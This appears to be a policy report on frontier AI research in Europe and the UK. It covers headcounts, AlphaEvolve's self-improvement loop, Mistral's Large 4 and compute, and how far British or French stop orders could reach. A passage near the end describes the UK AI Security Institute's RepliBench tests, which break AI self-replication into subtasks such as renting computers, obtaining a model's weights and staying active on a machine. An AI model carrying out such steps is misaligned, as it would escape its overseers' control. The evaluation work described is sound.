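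In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to do safety research with the UK's AI Security Institute on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models and on AI's effects on employment and users' emotions (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). The institute also tests Google DeepMind's models before or after release, but under a voluntary agreement.

Training a frontier model involves teams for data, software, chips, model design and testing. The public evidence does not show which of these teams are wholly in one country, so it is unclear whether London or California could build a Gemini model alone.

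### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's best-documented system for automating AI research is AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to improve computer programs through repeated trial and error. It can change whole files with hundreds of lines of code, whereas its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, could evolve only a single short function.

Novikov and colleagues describe the process in the laboratory's 2025 white paper, *AlphaEvolve*:

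1. An engineer provides a working program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a second program that automatically scores each new version.
2. AlphaEvolve selects an earlier version from its database and places it in a prompt, along with other promising versions and their scores.
3. Gemini models propose changes to the code. The original system used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer, better ones.
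4. The evaluator runs the new version. It can begin with quick tests, so that poor versions fail before they use much computing time.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the new version and its score, then starts again. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, because an unusual program with a middling score may lead to a much better one.

Google used this process to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. A small program called a kernel splits each matrix into tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory, and the best tile size depends on the matrix's shape. Engineers asked AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for choosing tile sizes, and the evaluator measured how long the kernel took to run. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve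 cut the engineering time for this kind of work from months to days.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, no more jobs fit on it, even if much of its processor is idle. The new rule reduces this waste, recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That figure covers Google's general computing, so it doesn't mean Google gained 0.7% more AI chips for research.

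AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in the design of a forthcoming Google AI chip, and engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. In separate work, AlphaEvolve sped up a widely used kernel for Nvidia's chips by 32%.

These are Google's own measurements, and the direct effect on Gemini was small. A 100-day training run would finish one day sooner. Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and noted that such improvements took months to feed back into a better AlphaEvolve. But the savings apply to every later run that uses the new code and add to any other improvements.

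AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Kernel speed is easy to measure, but no simple program can assess whether a new research direction is worth pursuing. People also chose the problems and decided which results to use. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, too, models seemed to do worse when they couldn't see how their work would be scored.

It is unclear how much of the AlphaEvolve team works in London. AlphaEvolve's search runs wherever Google hosts the Gemini models and the evaluators, so it could continue after a London researcher who started it stopped work.

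### Automated research since AlphaEvolve

By late 2026 AI had a broader role in building Gemini. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, and that this explained the recent jump in the abilities of Google's models. He said Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

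This claim goes well beyond a 1% saving in training time, but it is a general statement from the head of the laboratory, not a measurement. It also doesn't specify whether the models mostly write code for human researchers or run whole experiments by themselves.

Google DeepMind also has systems that automate research outside AI. Its AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, is a group of Gemini agents that propose scientific hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament. Scientists then choose which surviving hypotheses to test. Under the December 2025 agreement with the British government, UK scientists get priority access to the co-scientist and AlphaEvolve.

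As part of the same agreement, Google DeepMind planned to open its first automated laboratory in the UK in 2026 to look for new materials, such as superconductors that work at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Gemini would direct robots that make and test hundreds of materials a day, and a team of researchers would supervise the work, according to Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*.

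The materials laboratory would experiment on materials, not AI models, so it would not be doing automated AI research. It would be unusually easy to stop, though, because its robots and samples would be in Britain. Switching off the building's power would end the experiments even if Gemini was running in another country. Most of Google DeepMind's experiments are on software and need no equipment in London beyond a laptop.

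### The departures of 2026

Google DeepMind lost many well-known researchers in 2026. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found a company in London. In June, Jumper left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

On 5 August, Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini with Shazeer, so all three of Gemini's recent leaders had now left. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

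Current and former employees said the reasons for the departures included exhaustion, frustration at falling behind competitors, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some objected to Google's military work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June over a contract that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks.

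Data from Zeki, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, show that Google DeepMind was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, when it hired about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. That was down from about 12 for each departure in the second quarter of 2023. Nolan reported that Google DeepMind made 49% of such hires by major AI laboratories across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. That drop reflects increased hiring by competitors as well as any slowdown at Google DeepMind, so it doesn't show that the London office shrank.

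The laboratory probably ended the year with more specialists in language models and in systems that handle images and sound, although Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in these areas. Such specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left over 12 months but only 15.6% of those who joined. These percentages are misleading without the totals, because two people joined for each one who left. At that ratio, every 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists and the 200 arrivals about 31. The laboratory may still have lost some of its most experienced ones.

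Researchers who leave Google DeepMind may stay under British jurisdiction. According to Zeki, 25% of those who left in the 12 months to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all of which have offices in London. These figures are global, however, and don't show how many stayed in Britain.

### Did the reorganisation move work to California?

On the day Dean left, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. He became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, with few people reporting directly to him. Kavukcuoglu, who had been the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google.

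Hassabis lives and works in London, while Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three Google DeepMind engineers said the change was part of a wider shift of power to California. Staff described a constant "background pressure" to move things there.

Google denied this. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and its freedom over research. Both accounts could be partly true, since Google can keep its London teams in place while managers in California make more of the decisions.

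The shift in authority had begun earlier. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect and had him report directly to Pichai in that role, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). One of the engineers told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

There is much less evidence that research itself has moved. Neither the engineers nor Google described a London team closing or relocating. Google was recruiting for Gemini research in London a month before the reorganisation and had just opened the new King's Cross headquarters.

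The reorganisation could still weaken a British order to pause work on Gemini. Before August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive was in London, where British authorities could have served him with such an order. The person who now runs Gemini's development is in California. He could comply voluntarily, but he could also tell the American teams to continue and to take over the work stopped in London.

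## What research do Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do in Europe?

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all have AI researchers in Europe, though far fewer than Google DeepMind. Together they probably employ several hundred in the EU and the UK, around 8% of their research staff. Many of their other European employees sell AI services, support customers or deal with regulators.

The companies seldom publish how many researchers they have in a city, and most of the available counts come from announcements about new offices. Job titles don't help much in counting researchers, because OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, call many researchers and engineers "member of technical staff".

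### Meta's Paris laboratory

Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI laboratory in Paris in June 2015. It was the third site of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), after Menlo Park and New York. Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of neural networks, had founded FAIR in 2013 and led it from New York. The Paris laboratory recruited from France's strong mathematics schools and supervised doctoral students jointly with French universities. In 2018 it had about 30 researchers and engineers and ten doctoral students, and Facebook planned to raise those numbers to 60 and 40 by 2022.

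The laboratory is best known for its part in the first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023. Most of the 14 researchers who wrote the Llama paper worked in Paris. They trained models of four sizes and showed that a fairly small model could match a much larger one if it learned from more text. The version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. The largest version took about three weeks to train on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips.

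Meta offered Llama's weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. After that, a French order could have stopped the Paris team's further work but could not have recalled the model.

Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the authors, left within months to co-found Mistral, and several others joined them there. By mid-2025, only three of the 14 still worked at Meta. Other Paris researchers meanwhile helped build Llama 2 and Llama 3, working especially on post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions.

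### The cuts of 2025 and what remains in Paris

In 2025 Meta concentrated its frontier work in California. Llama 4 had a poor reception that April, and Meta soon hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A small group within it, TBD Lab, took over the most advanced models. FAIR joined the division but kept to longer-term research.

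That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. Just under 3,000 people remained. Meta did not disclose how many of the cuts were in Paris.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start his own company. He had not run FAIR day to day since 2018, and he had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence. His departure therefore did little to weaken Meta's work on frontier language models, though it gave FAIR's remaining staff in Paris another possible employer.

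Meta has not published a headcount for Paris since the cuts. The laboratory probably has between 50 and 150 researchers and doctoral students in late 2026, based on its earlier size. Shortly before the cuts, researchers in Paris contributed to FAIR projects including DINOv3 and Code World Model. DINOv3 learns to analyse images without labelled examples. Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights, learned from records of running programs to predict what each line of code will do.

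Code World Model is somewhat relevant to automated AI research, because an agent that can predict how code will behave should waste fewer experiments. Both projects involved training sizeable models, but neither produced Meta's leading general-purpose model. Halting FAIR's work in Paris would probably set back Meta's long-term research more than its next frontier model.

Meta also has AI researchers in London, where it competes with Google DeepMind for staff. It does not publish their number.

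### OpenAI in London

In 2023, OpenAI chose London for its first office outside the United States and planned from the start to do research there. In February 2026, it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It had around 30 researchers in London at the time and did not say how much it would invest, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026).

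Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the press that the company's London researchers had already worked on the GPT-5.2 model and on Codex, its coding agent (ITPro, *‘A huge vote of confidence’*). They are therefore helping to build both OpenAI's models and the tools that automate its research.

OpenAI also promised that London staff would "own key components" of its frontier model development, according to MLex's *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI* (2026). Owning a component here means having the main responsibility for it. If only the London team fully understood some part of a training system, stopping that team's work could delay a whole model. But OpenAI has not named the components, and engineers in San Francisco could presumably read the same code and take over.

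The London office has grown quickly since 2025, when OpenAI's British subsidiary averaged 110 staff. By April 2026 about 200 people worked there in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. OpenAI had just leased a King's Cross office with room for 544 and planned to more than double its London workforce. A week before announcing the lease, it had paused Stargate UK, its project to install AI chips in Britain.

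OpenAI has not updated its figure of 30 researchers. They made up about 15% of the London staff in early 2026, and the same share of a full King's Cross office would be about 80 researchers. The number could be considerably higher if OpenAI does make London its main research site abroad.

The subsidiary's accounts, which Ingham examined, show that it spent £117.8 million on research and development in 2025, up from £48.2 million the year before, and charged this work to its American parent. At the average cost of £2.3 million per employee, that would pay for about 50 people. This is more than 30, but some may have been engineers whom OpenAI does not call researchers, and its researchers may cost more than average.

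According to the accounts, OpenAI's British subsidiary has its own employees, unlike DeepMind Technologies. A stop order addressed to the subsidiary would therefore reach the researchers' employer directly.

### OpenAI in Dublin and other EU cities

OpenAI runs its EU business from Dublin. It had more than 120 employees in Ireland in October 2026 and had announced at least 450 new jobs there since July, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*. Much of the work of OpenAI's Irish company involves regulation because it is legally responsible for EU users' personal data.

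Some of the new staff will support an Applied AI Lab. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, Applied AI Lab, in Dublin* that the lab is meant to help European businesses use OpenAI's systems. Connecting a finished model to a customer's software takes skilled engineers, but it is very different from building the next model, so a stop order limited to frontier research might not affect the Dublin lab.

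OpenAI has smaller offices in Paris, Munich and Brussels, which mainly handle sales, customer support and policy.

### Anthropic in London and the EU

London is also Anthropic's main research site inside EU or UK jurisdiction. In April 2026, Anthropic had more than 200 employees there, including around 60 AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in a region that includes the UK, gave these figures when the company announced a new office for around 800 people. The new office is in the Knowledge Quarter, the same area as Google DeepMind and Meta, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026).

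Some of this growth may come at the expense of other British employers. Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that the American companies were taking record amounts of office space while the boom squeezed local start-ups. A researcher who leaves a London start-up for Anthropic increases Anthropic's British staff but not the number of AI researchers in Britain.

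Anthropic's London office concentrates on safety, which makes it an awkward target for a stop order. AI safety researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users, and look for ways to prevent it. An order halting all of Anthropic's research in London would stop dozens of people from doing this work, while most of the staff who make its models more capable would carry on in California.

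The British government could exempt safety research, but it would then need a way to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable. For example, the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic were correcting faults in models, but the same loop of proposing, training and scoring could make a model better at coding if someone changed what the score measures.

Anthropic's offices inside the EU mainly serve customers. In November 2025, it announced plans to add offices in Paris and Munich to its existing one in Dublin, as part of an expansion to meet foreign demand for its Claude models, according to Reuters' *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich* (2025). When Anthropic announced more than 100 new roles in Dublin and London that year, the only European office it described as "research-focused" was Zurich.

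Anthropic wanted to lease around 25,000 square feet in Dublin over three to five years, and OpenAI wanted a similar amount, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025). At the density of OpenAI's planned King's Cross office, each company's space would hold about 150 people.

### Microsoft's two research organisations

Microsoft's European researchers belong to two organisations with different aims. The older one, Microsoft Research, opened a laboratory in Cambridge, England, in 1997, its first outside the United States. The Cambridge staff work on many areas of computer science and have historically numbered more than 100. In 2022 Microsoft Research set up an AI for Science group with teams in Cambridge, Amsterdam and Berlin.

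The science teams train their own models. MatterGen, for example, proposes new crystalline materials with properties a scientist specifies, such as a certain strength or magnetism. But such models are small and specialised compared with frontier AI.

Microsoft AI, which develops general-purpose models and the Copilot assistant, is closer to the frontier. In April 2024 its head, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, announced a London office under Jordan Hoffmann, a researcher who had also worked at DeepMind. Hoffmann was first author of an influential 2022 paper known by the name of its model, Chinchilla. The Chinchilla paper showed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between making a language model larger and training it on more text. Many developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

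The London team's task was to improve language models and build the infrastructure and tools for training them. In August 2025 Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. Microsoft has not published the London team's size or its role in developing that model, so it is hard to assess how important the team is to Microsoft's frontier work.

### Nvidia, Amazon and Apple

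Several other American companies have AI research teams in Europe. Nvidia's group in Helsinki created StyleGAN, which in 2018 could generate convincing photographs of people who did not exist. Amazon has researchers in Cambridge and in Tübingen, Germany. Apple has a team in Zurich whose work includes computer vision.

Most of the research these teams publish is about images, speech and general machine learning methods. A stop order limited to frontier AI might therefore exclude much of it, even though a frontier laboratory could later use the results.

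### The Zurich offices

Zurich has ETH, one of Europe's leading technical universities, and a large Google engineering office. American laboratories have built teams there largely by hiring from Google DeepMind. OpenAI recruited Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai in December 2024 to open a Zurich office, and Meta hired all three about six months later. Neil Houlsby, who leads Anthropic's Zurich office, also came from Google DeepMind. All four had worked on the Vision Transformer, a 2020 model that applied the design behind modern language models to images. Microsoft AI opened its Zurich office around the same time, with former Google DeepMind specialists in audio and vision.

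Anthropic's Zurich team is still small. In November 2026, about 20 people listed AI development jobs at Anthropic there on LinkedIn, and about half had joined in the previous six months, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026). The true number could differ slightly, since not everyone has an up-to-date profile.

Anthropic may open a much larger office in Zurich. A Swiss newspaper reported that the company had rented space for about 150 desks in a former post office, and that the space should be ready in the first half of 2027. The property agents confirmed only that an international technology company had taken the space. Inside IT reported that Apple and Meta had also recently secured new offices in the city.

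A British or EU stop order would not apply to these Swiss teams. If Britain halted a project in London, colleagues in Zurich could continue it with the same code and only an hour's time difference. They have few people to do this now, but Anthropic would have far more if it filled 150 desks there.

### What share of their researchers work inside the EU or the UK?

None of the four companies publishes a count of its researchers by country, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The estimate is easiest for Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If between 25% and 40% of them do research, Anthropic has roughly 1,300 to 2,100 research staff. It had around 60 safety researchers in London in April. Allowing for other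 kinds of research and for growth since then, it may have 70 to 200 research staff there, or between 3% and 15% of its total research staff.

The OpenAI estimate assumes that the number of researchers in London has grown from 30 in February to between 40 and 120. The Meta estimate covers Paris and London and uses the size of the division that remained after the 2025 cuts as an upper limit on research staff. The Microsoft estimate combines Microsoft Research with Microsoft AI. The worldwide totals for OpenAI and Microsoft, and the European researcher counts for Meta and Microsoft, are little better than informed guesses.

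| Company | Main research sites in the EU and UK | Researchers there | Research staff worldwide | Share in the EU and UK | Share at the midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Paris, London | 100–250 | 2,000–3,000 | 3–13% | 7% |
| OpenAI | London | 40–120 | 1,000–2,000 | 2–12% | 5% |
| Anthropic | London | 70–200 | 1,300–2,100 | 3–15% | 8% |
| Microsoft | Cambridge, London, Amsterdam, Berlin | 100–300 | 1,500–2,500 | 4–20% | 10% |
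| All four | | 310–870 | 5,800–9,600 | 3–15% | 8% |

Microsoft's high share is somewhat misleading, because many of its Cambridge researchers work on subjects far from frontier AI. Without Microsoft, the combined share falls to about 7%.

Even the highest total, 870 researchers, is smaller than Google DeepMind's workforce in Britain. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* put that workforce at around 2,000, although the figure may include staff who don't do research. The balance could change within a year or two, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's new London offices will have room for more than 1,300 people in total, about three times as many as the two companies employed there in April 2026.

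## Which European companies and public bodies do frontier research?

Mistral, in Paris, builds the most capable general-purpose models of any independent European company. Four newer companies with offices in Paris, Freiburg or London have raised about $3 billion in total, mostly to try approaches that differ from the American laboratories' large language models. Britain also has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models but doesn't build them.

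### Who owns and runs Mistral?

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, the two Llama authors who had left Meta. Mensch is chief executive, Lacroix chief technology officer and Lample chief scientist. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Lample's science team has grown from three researchers to roughly 300. Mistral operates in 20 countries, and it is unclear how many of the 300 work in France.

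In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Other investors included Nvidia, several American investment firms and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Mistral didn't publish the size of each stake. But if the whole €3 billion bought new shares, they made up at most about 14% of the company, so the round alone can't have given Samsung control.

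Mistral has foreign shareholders but remains under French jurisdiction. Its parent company is French and based in Paris, so a French stop order could bind the whole company, whereas a British order to DeepMind Technologies would reach only a subsidiary of Alphabet.

Governments also have a financial interest in Mistral. The French public investment bank Bpifrance and the state of Luxembourg are shareholders. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the September round, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. France and the EU would therefore lose money if they ordered Mistral to stop work for long.

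### How Mistral trained Large 4

Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, came out in 2023. The company trained it on chips rented from CoreWeave and on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. Mistral trained its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch over about two months, using 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own cluster. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the cluster was in France and drew 10 MW (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A French order to cut the power could therefore have halted the training run.

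Large 4 has about a trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with much of its network divided into parts called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model selects 4 of its 128 experts and also uses one that handles every token. It therefore takes much less computation to train and run than an ordinary model of the same size.

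A rough estimate for training Large 4 is 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. This assumes that 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs ran for 60 days at 35% of their top speed. Each GPU can do about 2.5 million billion calculations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. The true figure could easily be twice as high, because Mistral may have used a faster, lower-precision format. OpenAI used at least 26 times as many chips for GPT-6 Astra.

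Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and continued to improve it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Three more weeks of this training raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%.

### What a stop order could do about Large 4

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, so anyone can now download the model. At one byte per weight, it fits on about eight H200 chips, or one server. The licence requires companies that offer the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Mistral (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). But it can't physically prevent anyone from running a copy.

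As with Llama, a French stop order could halt further work on the model but not recall it. Mistral advertises this as a benefit. An American export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks in June 2026. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare now worry about losing access to closed models, and that nobody can cut off access to a model whose weights are public.

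### Does Mistral automate its own research?

Mistral has not published figures on automated AI research comparable to those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its engineers probably use AI to write code, since Mistral sells a coding agent called Vibe. But there is no public evidence that its agents propose and judge experiments on their own.

Reinforcement learning is also largely automatic, but the company chooses the tasks the model practises and designs the training method. An automated researcher, by contrast, would try to improve that method.

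Mistral's models may not yet be good enough to automate research. Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of 70 scientific research tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of them, while the best open-weight model (one with downloadable weights) solved 13%. Most open-weight models it tested solved under 10%. These results came out two days before the weights of Mistral's Large 4, so they don't include its final version. They still suggest a laboratory relying on open-weight models would be at a serious disadvantage in automating research.

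### How far does Large 4 trail the leading models?

Large 4 scores less than half as high as the best American models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The table shows scores from late October 2026, except Large 4's, which Maier reported in November. Newer American models have raised the top score since then.

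| Model | Developer | Weights available in late October? | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Not yet | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Yes | 26 |

The preview had scored 38 on an older, easier version of the index, so the model did not get worse. That score made it the best model from outside the United States and China, though several Chinese open-weight models ranked above it, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026).

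Large 4 does better at coding. On Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, it scored 48%, which Mistral describes as effectively tied with GLM-5.3, and it used 47% fewer tokens per task. But it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well below the 60.9% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Mistral also claims to have the best open-weight model for coding, but its lead is small compared with how much scores can change with the test setup. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether the maintainer of a software project would accept an agent's changes, Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark with its own agent software, a recent version of the DeepSeek model scored 28%, almost nine percentage points above the DeepSeek score Mistral reported.

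In cybersecurity, Mistral claims that Large 4 succeeded 82% of the time when asked to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then repair it, the highest score of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the result doesn't show that Large 4 is more skilled than they are. Two Chinese open-weight models score higher than Large 4 on a broader cybersecurity index, according to Mistral's own chart.

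### Mistral's data centres and how it pays for them

Mistral's main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, in a data centre built by the French company Eclairion. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for the site. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reported that these would bring the site's total capacity to 44 MW. That is about 2% of the 2 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for the continent by the end of 2026. Each GB300 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so the new GPUs would provide about 35,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the computing power at Waltham Cross.

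Seven banks made the loan, including Bpifrance, BNP Paribas and HSBC. Linklaters, the law firm that advised them, calls it Europe's first limited-recourse financing of GPUs. Lenders in such a loan depend mainly on the project for repayment and have limited claims on the borrower's other assets. A long shutdown at Bruyères-le-Châtel could therefore hurt the banks as well as Mistral.

Mistral will use only part of this capacity for research. The site will be used to train models for Mistral and its customers, and to run finished ones. Some capacity will go to Nvidia, according to Gide, Mistral's law firm. In July, Microsoft made a multi-billion-dollar commitment to use part of the infrastructure Mistral is building in Europe, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Mistral thus has American companies as investors, suppliers and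 customers.

The company aims to have 200 MW of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. Its leased data centre at Borlänge in Sweden should add about 23 MW from 2027. According to AI World, the much larger campus at Fouju is one of a few projects that account for most of France's planned capacity.

Mistral sells some of the capacity in advance to help finance the expansion. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how companies buy "European Compute Units" now and spend them on Mistral's computing services once the data centres open. They commit for around five years and can't leave early. The first five buyers are ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution.

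These contracts help Mistral borrow, but they are weaker evidence of demand than they look. ASML led Mistral's previous funding round in 2025, so it has an interest in Mistral's success beyond its need for compute. The buyers also take on the risk that Mistral will build the capacity late. Stanciuc reported in August that almost none of the planned gigawatt existed yet.

### The newer companies

Four newer companies have raised large sums for AI research. The amounts date from each company's funding announcement, and some companies may have raised more since.

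| Company | Main locations | Money raised | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Paris, with offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore | About $1 billion (March 2026) | AI that understands the physical world |
| Black Forest Labs | Freiburg and San Francisco | More than $450 million (by December 2025) | Models that generate and edit images |
| Ineffable Intelligence | London | About $1.1 billion (April 2026) | AI that learns from its own experience |
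| Recursive Superintelligence | San Francisco and London | At least $500 million (2026) | AI that improves itself |

None of the four is known to own a large data centre, so they probably rent most of their compute from cloud companies. The chips they rent could be in any country. Nvidia has invested in all four.

Yann LeCun started AMI Labs after leaving Meta. The company builds world models, which predict how a situation will change and what effect an action would have. LeCun prefers a design called JEPA. Given the start of a video in which a glass of water slides towards the edge of a table, a video generator would predict every pixel of the next few seconds, including the exact pattern of the splash. A JEPA model predicts only a compressed description of what happens, so it can ignore details that nobody could foresee.

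Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, shows how this can work. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could plan simple movements for a robot arm. The model had 1.2 billion weights, far fewer than frontier language models have. If AMI Labs succeeds, it could find a new way to build highly capable AI, but it isn't competing to build the best language model, and automating AI research is not its main aim.

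The founders of Black Forest Labs, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser, helped invent the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method compresses images into a much smaller form and generates new ones in that form, which saves a lot of computing. The company's FLUX models are among the leading image generators. A stop order limited to general-purpose AI would probably not cover these models.

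David Silver founded the London company Ineffable Intelligence after leaving Google DeepMind. He believes that learning mainly from human writing will limit language models. The company plans to train AI through reinforcement learning in simulations, so that the AI discovers knowledge for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The British government's Sovereign AI fund is one of its investors.

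Silver has also worked on AI that improves AI. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, he and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system that discovered its own rule for reinforcement learning. Many agents practised in different simulated environments while another network adjusted their shared learning rule, keeping changes that raised their scores. The final rule beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games. Ineffable Intelligence could build on this work, though its stated goal is broader.

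Recursive Superintelligence is the most explicit about wanting AI to improve AI. Its founders include Richard Socher, an American entrepreneur, and Tim Rocktäschel, who led a Google DeepMind team in London. They want to automate the whole research process, from choosing an idea to testing it, so that each version of the system helps build the next.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as a taskforce in 2023 and has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from the leading laboratories. It can use Britain's public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI.

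AISI often tests frontier models before release. It examines whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computer networks or get around the developer's safeguards. It also studies whether models could escape human control. For example, its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, split self-replication into smaller tasks such as renting computers, obtaining a copy of a model's weights and staying active on a machine.

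AISI tests hacking ability by building mock computer networks and measuring how far a model can get through them without human help. It found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

No British law requires companies to give AISI their models. An unreleased model usually runs only on the developer's own servers, often in the United States, so AISI can't test it unless the company provides a login. AISI may also want a version with weaker safeguards, to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. But AISI could download a model with public weights, such as Mistral's Large 4, and test it without asking the developer.

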